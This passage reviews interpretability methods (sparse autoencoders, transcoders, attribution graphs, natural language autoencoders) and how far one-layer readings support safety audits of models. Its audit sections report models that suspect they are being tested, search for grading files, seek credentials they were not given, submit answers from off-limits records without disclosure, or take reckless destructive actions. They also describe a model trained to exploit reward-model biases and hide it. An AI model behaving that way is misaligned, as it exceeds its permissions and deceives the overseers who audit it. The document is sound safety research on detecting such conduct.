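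As Templeton and colleagues expected, the residual stream adds some of these pieces together, but not all. If layers 18 and 19 each write a feature at strength 1, a dictionary after layer 20 receives it at strength 2, while a dictionary on either MLP's output receives it at strength 1. If layers 21 and 22 also each write the feature at strength 1, its full strength is 4, and the dictionary after layer 20 receives only half of it.

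The pieces of a feature that different layers write may also point in different directions. Suppose the finished features for contract law and criminal law are $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. The layers up to 20 write $(1, 0)$ for both, and later layers add $(0, 1)$ or $(0, -1)$. A dictionary after layer 20 could have a latent for law in general, but it could not separate the two subjects using these two entries. Whatever distinguishes them must already be in the layer cut in another form, because the later layers compute only from the layer cut.

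### How similar neighbouring layers are

The faster the residual stream's contents change, the more a reader misses between two dictionaries. If most latents stayed active from one layer to the next, a reader with a dictionary at every tenth layer would miss little.

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, tested this by training one SAE on the residual vectors of every layer, so that the same latents could be followed from layer to layer. They found that a latent was usually active at only one layer for a given token, and that this layer changed from token to token. They had expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on in the layers above it.

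They measured how widely a latent's activity spreads across layers with the variance of the layer number. Suppose a latent is active only at layer 3 for one token and only at layer 9 for another, with equal strength. The variance is 0 for each token but 9 over both tokens together. In the Pythia models, a latent's variance for a single token was only about 1–10% of its variance over all tokens. A latent could therefore be active at many layers overall but still be easy to miss on any particular token.

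The information may persist after a latent stops being active, because the same concept may continue along a slightly different direction and activate another latent. Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for this drift by translating each layer's vectors into the last layer's terms before passing them to the SAE. Latents then stayed active over somewhat more layers per token, but the overall result was similar. The SAE itself may also make latents inactive at some layers, because it kept only the 32 largest activations at each layer. A latent ranked 33rd would be dropped even though its direction was still present. In larger models, the residual vectors of adjacent layers were more alike, and latents were active at more layers.

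Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, measured the similarity in a way that allows for drift. They fitted a matrix $A$ and an offset $c$ that best predict the residual vector at one layer from the vector at an earlier one:

$$x^{(m)} \approx A\,x^{(\ell)} + c$$

In Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 9B, such maps explained a large fraction of the later layer's variance. In Gemma, the fraction fell as the layers got further apart.

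This result gives the bottleneck argument weaker support than it appears to. If $a$ and $b$ in the drill example are independent and each is 1 half the time, the best linear prediction of their exclusive-or is 0.5 for every text. The map then explains all of the variance in $a$ and $b$, which the stream carries forward, and none of the variance in their exclusive-or. If the three features had equal variance, the map would explain two-thirds of the total but miss the only feature the model computed between the layers. In models where one direction accounts for most of the variance, a map could also score well by predicting little besides that direction.

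Poduval and colleagues used the maps to train a new kind of dictionary, in which each later SAE reconstructs only what the map from the previous selected layer can't predict. This is close to the remedy Caples and colleagues proposed for their four dictionaries. The new dictionaries explained less of the variance in Pythia's residual vectors than ordinary ones did, 78–86% compared with 82–90%. But when the researchers spliced dictionaries into several layers of Gemma at once, the new ones raised the model's cross-entropy less, by 0.74–1.09 compared with 1.59–2.37.

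Poduval and colleagues conclude that their method shifts a dictionary's capacity from information the model carries forward to information it computes with. The comparison with ordinary SAEs is not quite even, because the reconstruction at a later layer builds on the earlier reconstructions and so draws on the latents of several dictionaries, while an ordinary SAE has only its own. The new dictionaries were also usually worse at removing a misleading attribute from Pythia without damaging useful information.

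### Dictionaries on every sublayer

Researchers have to instrument the sublayers to see the computation itself. Samuel Marks and colleagues do this in "Sparse Feature Circuits" by using SAEs on every sublayer. In the drill example, an SAE on layer 21's MLP output would have an active latent for the disagreement, showing that the model computes it there. An SAE on layer 24's MLP output would show that this layer turns the disagreement into a request for confirmation.

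The method then has to estimate which latents cause the model's behaviour. Switching them off one at a time would take one run per latent, so researchers usually approximate. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, explain the basic version. Run the model on an ordinary prompt and on a slightly altered one, and let $f$ and $f'$ be a latent's activations in the two runs. If $M$ measures the behaviour, for example the log-probability of the correct answer, the estimated effect of the latent is

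$$(f' - f)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial f}$$

One backward pass through the model gives the slope $\partial M / \partial f$ for every latent at once, but an estimate based on the slope at a single point can be wrong. Suppose both reports mention a drill and the altered prompt removes the user's statement, so the disagreement rises from 0 to 1. With the first pair of neurons, both inputs are exactly zero on the original prompt. Software usually takes the slope of a ReLU at zero to be zero, so the estimated effect of removing the statement is zero. A refinement called integrated gradients averages the slope over several points between the two runs. The slope is −1 everywhere between $a = 0$ and $a = 1$, so the estimate becomes $(0-1) \times (-1) = 1$, which matches the actual change.

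Few outside researchers could afford to train SAEs for a whole model, so this work depends on public collections. The main ones are Gemma Scope, for Google's Gemma 2 models, and its successor for Gemma 3. Li and Subramani used the Gemma Scope SAEs on the residual stream after each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers, with 425,984 latents in total. Even with a dictionary at every layer, the share of variance left unexplained on their prompts ranged from 6% in the lowest layer to 53% in layer 22.

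An SAE on an MLP's output has the same limitation as one on the residual stream, at a finer scale. It describes the MLP's output but not how the MLP computes that output from its input.

### Transcoders

A transcoder replaces that step with a sparse version of it. Its encoder reads the MLP's input $y$, and its decoder rebuilds the MLP's output:

$$\text{MLP}(y) \approx c + \sum_n \text{ReLU}(e_n \cdot y + b_n)\, d_n$$

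For layer 21, two latents would be enough. One is active when only the user mentions a drill, the other when only the log does, and both add "the reports disagree" to the residual stream. The first latent's encoder has a weight of +1 for the user's statement and −1 for the log's. These weights are the same on every prompt, so they describe a general rule, whereas an SAE's active latents describe a single prompt.

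In a large model, the weights are much harder to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues found that because millions of latents share the stream, nearly every pair has some weight between them. Many of the largest weights connect latents that are never active together, so they don't affect what the model does. When the researchers accounted for how strongly each pair is active together in real text, many more of the top connections made sense.

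Cross-layer superposition is a particular problem for ordinary transcoders. If four MLPs each write a quarter of a feature, each transcoder needs its own latent for it. Ameisen and colleagues therefore used cross-layer transcoders, whose latents read the stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. If $y^{(\ell)}$ is the stream entering the MLP of layer $\ell$, the latents and the reconstructed MLP output are

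$$f^{(\ell)} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(E^{(\ell)} y^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad \hat{m}^{(\ell)} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} D^{(k \to \ell)} f^{(k)}$$

JumpReLU sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. The matrix $E^{(\ell)}$ contains the encoder directions at layer $\ell$, and $D^{(k \to \ell)}$ contains what the latents of layer $k$ write at layer $\ell$. Training makes all the reconstructed MLP outputs as accurate as possible while keeping few latents active. One latent can now account for all four quarters of a smeared feature.

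Cross-layer transcoders take more computation than per-layer transcoders because a model with $L$ layers needs $L(L+1)/2$ decoder matrices instead of $L$, which is 3,240 instead of 80 for an 80-layer model. Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million latents on a small 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest one for the small model had an average of 88 active latents per token and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest one for Haiku had an average of 235 active latents per token and an error of about 21.7%.

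They then replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model with the largest transcoder and kept the attention sublayers. The altered model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. They had chosen prompts on which the original predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence, so easy predictions did not inflate the score. Still, the errors clearly built up from layer to layer.

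### Attribution graphs

To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the transcoder's reconstruction errors back, as Marks and colleagues do, and also fix the attention patterns and the scale of each normalisation step at their values from the original run. The resulting model gives exactly the original output on that prompt, however inaccurate the transcoder is.

With all of this fixed, the only nonlinear step left is the latents' own threshold. The input to any latent $t$ is then an exact sum of contributions from earlier nodes:

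$$h_t = \sum_s f_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $s$ runs over earlier latents, the token embeddings and the errors, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the sum over every route from $s$ to $t$ through the stream and the fixed attention heads. Each contribution is an arrow in an attribution graph. A short prompt can have millions of arrows, so pruning keeps only the nodes with the most influence on the output. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.

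For "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the graph has several parallel paths. One computes the answer's last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Others estimate the size of the sum with varying precision. The paths combine near the end to give 95. Latents for particular combinations, such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", exist because of the parallelogram constraint, which prevents any single latent from recognising every pair of numbers with the same sum directly from the two numbers.

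Ameisen and colleagues tested this account by changing the latents in the model itself. When they reversed the activations for "ends in 6", Haiku answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became that of 9 plus 9. Reversing "ends in 9" gave 91, which doesn't fit the same pattern (6 plus 6 ends in 2), so the exact digits shouldn't be given much weight. But the two kinds of path were clearly separate.

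Almost none of the latents in this computation represent the complete answer until the last layers. A dictionary in the middle of the model would show only the components of the sum, and someone reading it might reasonably conclude that the model had not solved the problem.

The graphs also have gaps. For example, they don't show why attention heads attend where they do, because the method takes attention patterns as given. When the 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the graph traced each of the three letters to its word but showed almost no role for "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mainly affects where the attention heads attend.

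Error nodes are another gap, because they can't be traced back any further. One score for a graph is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than stopping at an error node. On one example prompt, this share was 61% for a cross-layer transcoder and 37% for ordinary transcoders with the same total number of latents.

The cross-layer design, which addresses cross-layer superposition, can also merge several steps that the model takes into one. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the ordinary transcoders showed a path of seven Copenhagen latents, each activating the next, while the cross-layer version reduced them to latents in layer 1. The cross-layer graph is easier to read, but it can't show the Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other over several layers, as the ordinary transcoders did. Ameisen and colleagues say that if the model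 itself works this way, the simpler graph is unfaithful to it.

They measured faithfulness more generally by making the same change in the original model and in the version with everything fixed. One layer later, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Graphs are therefore best treated as hypotheses to test on the original model, as in the addition example.

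### Whether a circuit describes a task

A graph or circuit for one prompt may be of little use for understanding the next. Li and Subramani tested this on six tasks, including addition, logic puzzles, science questions and the indirect-object task. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the 10% of units with the highest scores as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the units that appeared in at least half of these example circuits.

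They asked whether circuits are consistent, meaning that the same units recur from one example to another, and whether they are specific, meaning that removing a task's circuit harms that task more than removing another task's circuit does. In Gemma 2 2B they compared three kinds of unit:

| Unit | Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit |
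|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 91–100% on every task | none |
| Neurons | 9% on average | 30% |
| SAE latents | 17% on average | 28% |

The last column is the difference in accuracy between removing a task's own circuit and removing those of the other tasks, as a percentage of the model's original accuracy. Heads and whole MLPs recur reliably across examples, but they are largely the same ones for every task. Neurons and latents separate the tasks well, but most change from example to example. Latents had one advantage over neurons, in that the task circuits needed only about a tenth as many.

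On the indirect-object task, removing the 256 latents that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100%. But removing each example's own top latents lowered the log-probability of the correct name by at least 12, making the name more than 100,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared latents represent the sentence template, while the latents that identify the name differ between examples. This is consistent with the large circuit that Caples and colleagues found for the same task, which contained many individual names.

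The model may still have a general method when consistency is low. "Copy the name that appears only once" is one rule, but it involves different latents for Mary and for John, and a list of latents can't show what they have in common. Finding the rule would require looking at how the latents connect, or at the attention heads that do the copying.

The choice of scoring method is a more serious problem. Li and Subramani used two methods, integrated gradients and relevance patching. At the level of heads and MLPs, the circuits that the two methods found for the same task shared only 23% of their combined units. The circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks shared 56%. A researcher's choice of method could therefore affect the circuit more than the task does.

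Li and Subramani tested models of up to four billion parameters on tasks with short answers, and they tested SAE latents in only one model. They did not train SAEs for the other four models, which would have required 108, one per layer, and they did not test cross-layer transcoders. They leave open whether larger models have circuits that are both consistent and specific.

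## What a one-layer reading can support in a safety audit

The bottleneck argument's fourth premise is that knowing the contents of the stream is enough for the reader's purpose. In a safety audit, that purpose is usually to show either that a model represents something, such as a suspicion that it is being tested, and that this affects its behaviour, or that the model has no such representation. One confirmed finding at any layer and token position establishes that a representation is present, but showing that it is absent requires coverage, because it could be at a layer, at a position or along a direction that nobody has read.

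### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reports the tests the company ran before releasing the model, describes an audit that included a one-layer reading. Researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of a version from partway through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The SAE's reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other versions, so the researchers could use it to compare an early version with the final one.

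For each latent, they averaged the activation over all tokens in a set of texts, then ranked the latents by how much this average had risen. Some of the texts were tests that tempt a model to misbehave. On these tests, several of the ten latents that rose most were about fake or fictional content, including one active on fabricated terms and false statements and another active on text that looks machine-generated. This suggested that the model had become more inclined to treat the tests as artificial.

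To find out whether this affected behaviour, they used steering, which adds or subtracts a direction in the residual stream during a run. They subtracted 14 directions, one at a time, at every token position. Ten came from latents, and four were differences between the model's activations on contrasting prompts, such as one about a fictional scenario and one about a real one. They tested the model on 100 invented scenarios in which it could misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. Without steering, it never misbehaved, and more than 80% of the time its output mentioned that it was being tested. Subtracting any of the 14 directions made these remarks less common, and subtracting some of the directions raised the rate of misbehaviour, to 8–9% at most.

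A strong enough disturbance might make any model misbehave, so the researchers also steered with ten random latents at the same strength. The random latents reduced the remarks by less and never caused misbehaviour. Anthropic could not rule out that some of the directions mix awareness of being tested with ethical behaviour, but considered this unlikely because the contrasting prompts mention neither good nor bad conduct. The effect was a few percent on scenarios about sabotaging research and zero on scenarios about financial crime.

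This is good evidence that the model represents some tests as artificial and that this makes it behave better on them. Reading only one layer doesn't weaken that evidence, because nothing found in the other layers could invalidate the steering results, but it does limit how much of the behaviour the finding explains. In 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model, the activations of four of these latents only weakly distinguished good from bad behaviour when the model had not mentioned a test.

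The same audit's claim of absence is much weaker. Anthropic found no evidence of sophisticated strategic deception, and found no latents for deception or secrecy when it compared the two versions. It warns that the experiments are "far from airtight" and that an absence of evidence does not rule deception out. The comparison could have missed deception in three ways. A deception latent that was equally active in both versions would not have been among those that changed most. A latent that was active at only one token in a long text would not have been either, because averaging hides brief activity, as it does in turn-averaged SAEs. And the comparison could not have found a deception latent if the dictionary didn't contain one.

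### Flagging training transcripts for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic trained an SAE on one layer about two-thirds of the way through Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model from 2026. Researchers used the SAE to search transcripts from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts at tasks.

They started with a list of concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). For each concept, they found matching latents by comparing pairs of contrasting texts. They then recorded each latent's highest activation anywhere in a transcript and flagged the transcript if that value was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. Unlike the averages in the earlier audit, a maximum can reveal a latent that is active at only one token.

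A maximum also produces many false alarms. If an auditor used 20 latents that varied independently, about 18% of ordinary transcripts would exceed at least one threshold, since $1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 0.18$. Anthropic had Claude group the flagged transcripts and removed groups in which, for example, the model was only reading about deception or writing fiction about it. People then reviewed the most concerning groups.

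In one of the remaining transcripts, the model searched the file system for the files that would be used to grade it while a latent for strategic manipulation was active. In another, the model was supposed to delete some files but had no tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead. A latent for guilt over wrongdoing was active while it considered doing this.

Even a latent with a good label may not affect behaviour the way its label suggests. In one transcript, the model was searching for login credentials it had not been given, and a latent for unsafe and risky code was active. Subtracting the latent's direction made the model less likely to continue the search. Adding it also made the search less likely, because the model then called the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, adding a moderate amount of such a latent increased misbehaviour and adding more reduced it. A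 researcher who tried only one strength could draw the wrong conclusion about what the latent does.

Anthropic also drew a conclusion from inactive latents. Mythos Preview once had instructions to leave some database records unread, and the answer it needed was in those records. It wrote a search that was too broad and returned the answer, which it then submitted without disclosing the source. No concerning latents were active while it wrote the search, which Anthropic took as a sign that the excessive breadth was an accident. Latents for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active once the answer appeared.

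That later activity makes the earlier inactivity more informative, because it shows that the dictionary had latents for closely related concepts and that they worked on this transcript. If none of them had ever become active, the auditor could not have told whether the search was innocent or the dictionary had missed the intention. But the latents that became active were about possessing the answer, and detecting a plan to obtain it might have required a different latent.

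### Whether Anthropic claims completeness

These findings don't depend on one layer covering the model, and Anthropic doesn't claim that it does. The audit of Mythos Preview combined the dictionary with several other tools, and the researchers sometimes steered at more than one layer. They caution that they studied early versions of the model, which may behave differently from the final one. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the audit, adds that the SAEs may not be large enough to capture every relevant feature.

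The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 makes another claim of presence. It reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware that these actions are transgressive. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low and refers to a separate risk report for the reasons. Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* reports that Anthropic also described high-stakes risks from misalignment as low at that launch, in November 2026. A developer can rate the risk as low despite an incomplete reading, because it can also rely on behavioural tests and on safeguards that would limit the damage.

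People are more likely to claim completeness when they shorten the result. For example, "We found no deception latents among those that changed most" can easily become "the model has no deceptive aims". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for safety, warns that guarantees built on incomplete understanding "may fail unexpectedly".

### Natural language autoencoders

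A newer tool describes a residual vector in ordinary sentences, so its users don't have to label latents. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model they want to study. The first, the verbalizer, receives the vector $h$ from one layer and one token position and writes a short text $z$. The second, the reconstructor, receives only that text and has to rebuild the vector. Training makes the following error small:

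$$\|h - \text{AR}(z)\|^2$$

where $\text{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. If the text leaves out something important about the vector, the reconstruction gets worse, so the verbalizer learns to include it. To keep the text readable, the researchers first train both copies on summaries written by Claude. The finished autoencoders explain 60–80% of the variance.

These autoencoders read only one layer, usually in the middle of the model or somewhat later, so they share many of a dictionary's limitations. But a dictionary can only combine a fixed set of latents, while a verbalizer can write any sentence, including one about a concept the researchers had not thought of. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The verbalizer's texts mentioned Russian well before the model replied, which led the researchers to training data that paired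 prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language.

The verbalizer also produces false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that its claims about a passage's theme were right more often than its claims about details such as names and quotations. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring positions were also more likely to be true. They therefore recommend reading for themes and checking important findings with other methods.

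A good reconstruction, as measured by explained variance, doesn't guarantee that the text is true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a 2026 study from a research training programme, started training with deliberately bad guesses, such as a claim that a baking recipe was about dogs. The resulting autoencoder rebuilt the vectors almost as well as a normal one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. In the normal one, the share of plausible statements fell from 21% to 7.6% during training. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations for three Claude models became more informative with training. These results don't directly conflict, because a text can help someone guess a user's occupation even if most of its individual statements are wrong.

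Anthropic used a verbalizer to look for signs that Mythos Preview suspected a test without saying so. It read one position in each of the model's turns, the colon after the word "Assistant", where the model often stores information about its coming reply. Neither the verbalizer's text nor the model's reply showed awareness in 83.0% of turns, and the signs were ambiguous in 9.4%. The remaining 7.6% showed awareness, mostly without the model mentioning it. In ordinary coding sessions, the verbalizer found awareness in only seven of about 2,700 turns, which supports treating the 7.6% as evidence that awareness was present. The model may still have been aware in the turns without signs, because the awareness could have been at another position or layer. A linear probe for the same concept agreed only weakly with the verbalizer.

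Fraser-Taliente and colleagues probably underestimated how often a model was aware of being tested in one scenario because they read too few positions. They read 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if the text produced for any of them mentioned a test. In a scenario that tempts the model to commit blackmail, this method found less awareness than the model had openly expressed. Remarks about a test took up only a small part of the responses, which were thousands of tokens long. If such a remark covered 20 tokens out of 4,000, 50 random tokens would miss it about 78% of the time. Even tokens right next to the remarks often produced texts that didn't mention a test, so sampling wasn't the only problem.

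The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each vector, so reading every token would take a lot of computation, and the researchers consider it impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. They suggest using the verbalizer to generate hypotheses that slower methods can test. They also worry that a model may be unable to put some of what it represents into words. For instance, a model with a backdoor might not be able to describe the trigger, even though other methods could detect it.

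### A planted objective that disappears at a later layer

An auditor can't usually know what a reading has missed. Researchers get around this by training a model to have a hidden objective and checking whether auditors find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced such a model in 2025, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used it to test their autoencoders.

The model is a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained to seek high scores from reward models, which rate a language model's answers during training. Its training text included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. To succeed, an auditor has to find that the model's odd behaviour comes from deliberately exploiting biases it learned about in training.

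An autoencoder trained just before the middle of the model produced texts that mentioned reward-model bias and sometimes named the Oxford study. Texts from autoencoders trained two-thirds of the way through often mentioned individual biases, such as the one for chocolate, but did not mention reward models. Earlier research on the same kind of model had found no latents for reward-model bias in later layers.

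This is the most direct evidence in the system audits against relying on one layer. The layer cut two-thirds of the way through still determines that the model will add chocolate, as the layer-cut proof requires. But the auditor wants to know why the model adds it, and the reason was readable only in the earlier layer. The result comes from one planted objective in one small model, so it doesn't mean that the middle is always the better place to read. The SAE for Mythos Preview was also about two-thirds of the way through, but layers at the same relative depth in different models may not hold the same kind of information.

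Training a dictionary at a layer where another tool had worked did not make it reliably useful in an audit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an SAE at the earlier layer, where their autoencoder had worked, and gave both tools to AI agents that carried out the audit. The autoencoder helped the agents find the hidden objective even when they could not search the model's training data. The SAE didn't reliably help in any version of the test. It had latents for individual biases but none for the idea that reward models are biased.

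The SAE's training text probably explains this. An earlier version of the audit succeeded with an SAE trained on the planted documents and failed with one trained without them. In the new test, neither the SAE nor the autoencoder was trained on those documents, but the autoencoder started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights contained some knowledge of the Oxford study. It may have drawn on this knowledge as well as on the vector. The failure at the later layer suggests that the vector mattered, if those autoencoders also started as copies of that model.

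### How much a clean reading should reassure

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim, reads one layer and finds no sign of one. How much the auditor should lower that estimate depends on how likely the reading was to find the aim if it existed. The following probabilities are invented, and each assumes that the earlier steps succeeded.

| Step | Probability |
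|---|---|
| The relevant content crosses the layer at a position that the auditor reads | 0.9 |
| The dictionary captures it | 0.7 |
| The latent has a correct label | 0.8 |
| The auditor notices it among the other latents | 0.8 |

The chance of detection is $s = 0.9 \times 0.7 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \approx 0.40$, even though no single step is worse than 0.7. If $p$ is the initial probability and there are no false alarms, Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hidden aim after a clean reading:

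$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)} = \frac{0.1 \times 0.60}{0.1 \times 0.60 + 0.9} \approx 0.062$$

The clean reading therefore lowers the probability from 10% to about 6%. This is some evidence, but not much for deciding whether to release a model that could be dangerous. The same formula shows how much an improvement would help.

| Reading | Chance of detection | Probability of a hidden aim after finding nothing |
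|---|---|---|
| One layer, as above | 40% | 6.2% |
| One layer with a dictionary that captures everything | 58% | 4.5% |
| Two independent readings, each as above | 64% | 3.8% |
| A reading good enough to reach 1% | 91% | 1.0% |

To reach 1% with four equally reliable steps, each step would have to succeed about 98% of the time. Readings from two layers also wouldn't normally be independent. If both dictionaries were trained on the same text and are read by the same person, the two readings will tend to miss the same things.

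False alarms matter more when the auditor finds a suspicious latent than when the reading is clean. Suppose 5% of models without a hidden aim would still produce a suspicious latent. A clean reading would then leave a 6.5% probability of a hidden aim, almost the same as if there were no false alarms. A suspicious latent would raise the probability from 10% to only 47%, so a claim that a hidden aim is present also needs a check such as steering with random latents for comparison.

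All these figures assume the model has no special tendency to hide from the reading. If a developer trained the model to keep suspicious latents inactive, it might learn to represent the same aim in another way, and detection would become less likely. Anthropic avoided this with Mythos Preview by never using latent activations directly as a training signal, though it sometimes fixed training problems it had found through the latents.

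### What a coverage statement should report

A developer that offers a clean reading as evidence of safety should publish enough for outsiders to judge how much the reading could have missed. A coverage statement for a 60-layer model might contain these invented entries.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model | The released weights; standard attention, with no shared keys and values |
| Layers | SAEs after layers 20, 30 and 40; no dictionaries on sublayers |
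| Positions | Every token of 5,000 transcripts, including the model's own replies; highest and average activation of each latent |
| Variance | 82%, 80% and 77% explained on these transcripts |
| Behaviour after splicing | Same decision as the original model in 91% of transcripts |
| Reconstruction error | Probes applied to the full vector at the 1% of tokens with the largest errors |
| Planted behaviours | Auditors found 8 of 20, using dictionaries trained without the planted text |

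The developer should measure variance and splicing on the kind of text it is auditing, not on ordinary text. In this example, splicing changed the model's decision in 9% of transcripts. In those cases, either the decision depended on something in the reconstruction error, or the splice itself disrupted the model. An auditor should examine those transcripts before treating inactive latents as reassuring.

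The last entry is the most useful because it measures the whole process, including the labels and the people reading them. Its result can replace the invented 40% in the calculation, but 20 tests give only a rough estimate. With 8 successes out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the chance of detection runs from about 19% to 64%, so a clean reading would lower a 10% probability to somewhere between about 4% and 8%. Even if the auditors had found all 20, the true chance of detection could plausibly be as low as 86%, in which case a clean reading would lower the 10% to about 1.5%.

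Auditors shouldn't know what the developer has planted, and the planted behaviours should include some that are rare or that the model can explain innocently. The experiments with the Oxford study suggest that training the dictionary on the planted documents would make the test too easy. A real model's hidden aim might be harder to find than a planted one. The Haiku variant was trained on documents that named its objective and explained it in detail, while an aim that arose by accident in training might not correspond to a single concept that a latent or a sentence could describe.
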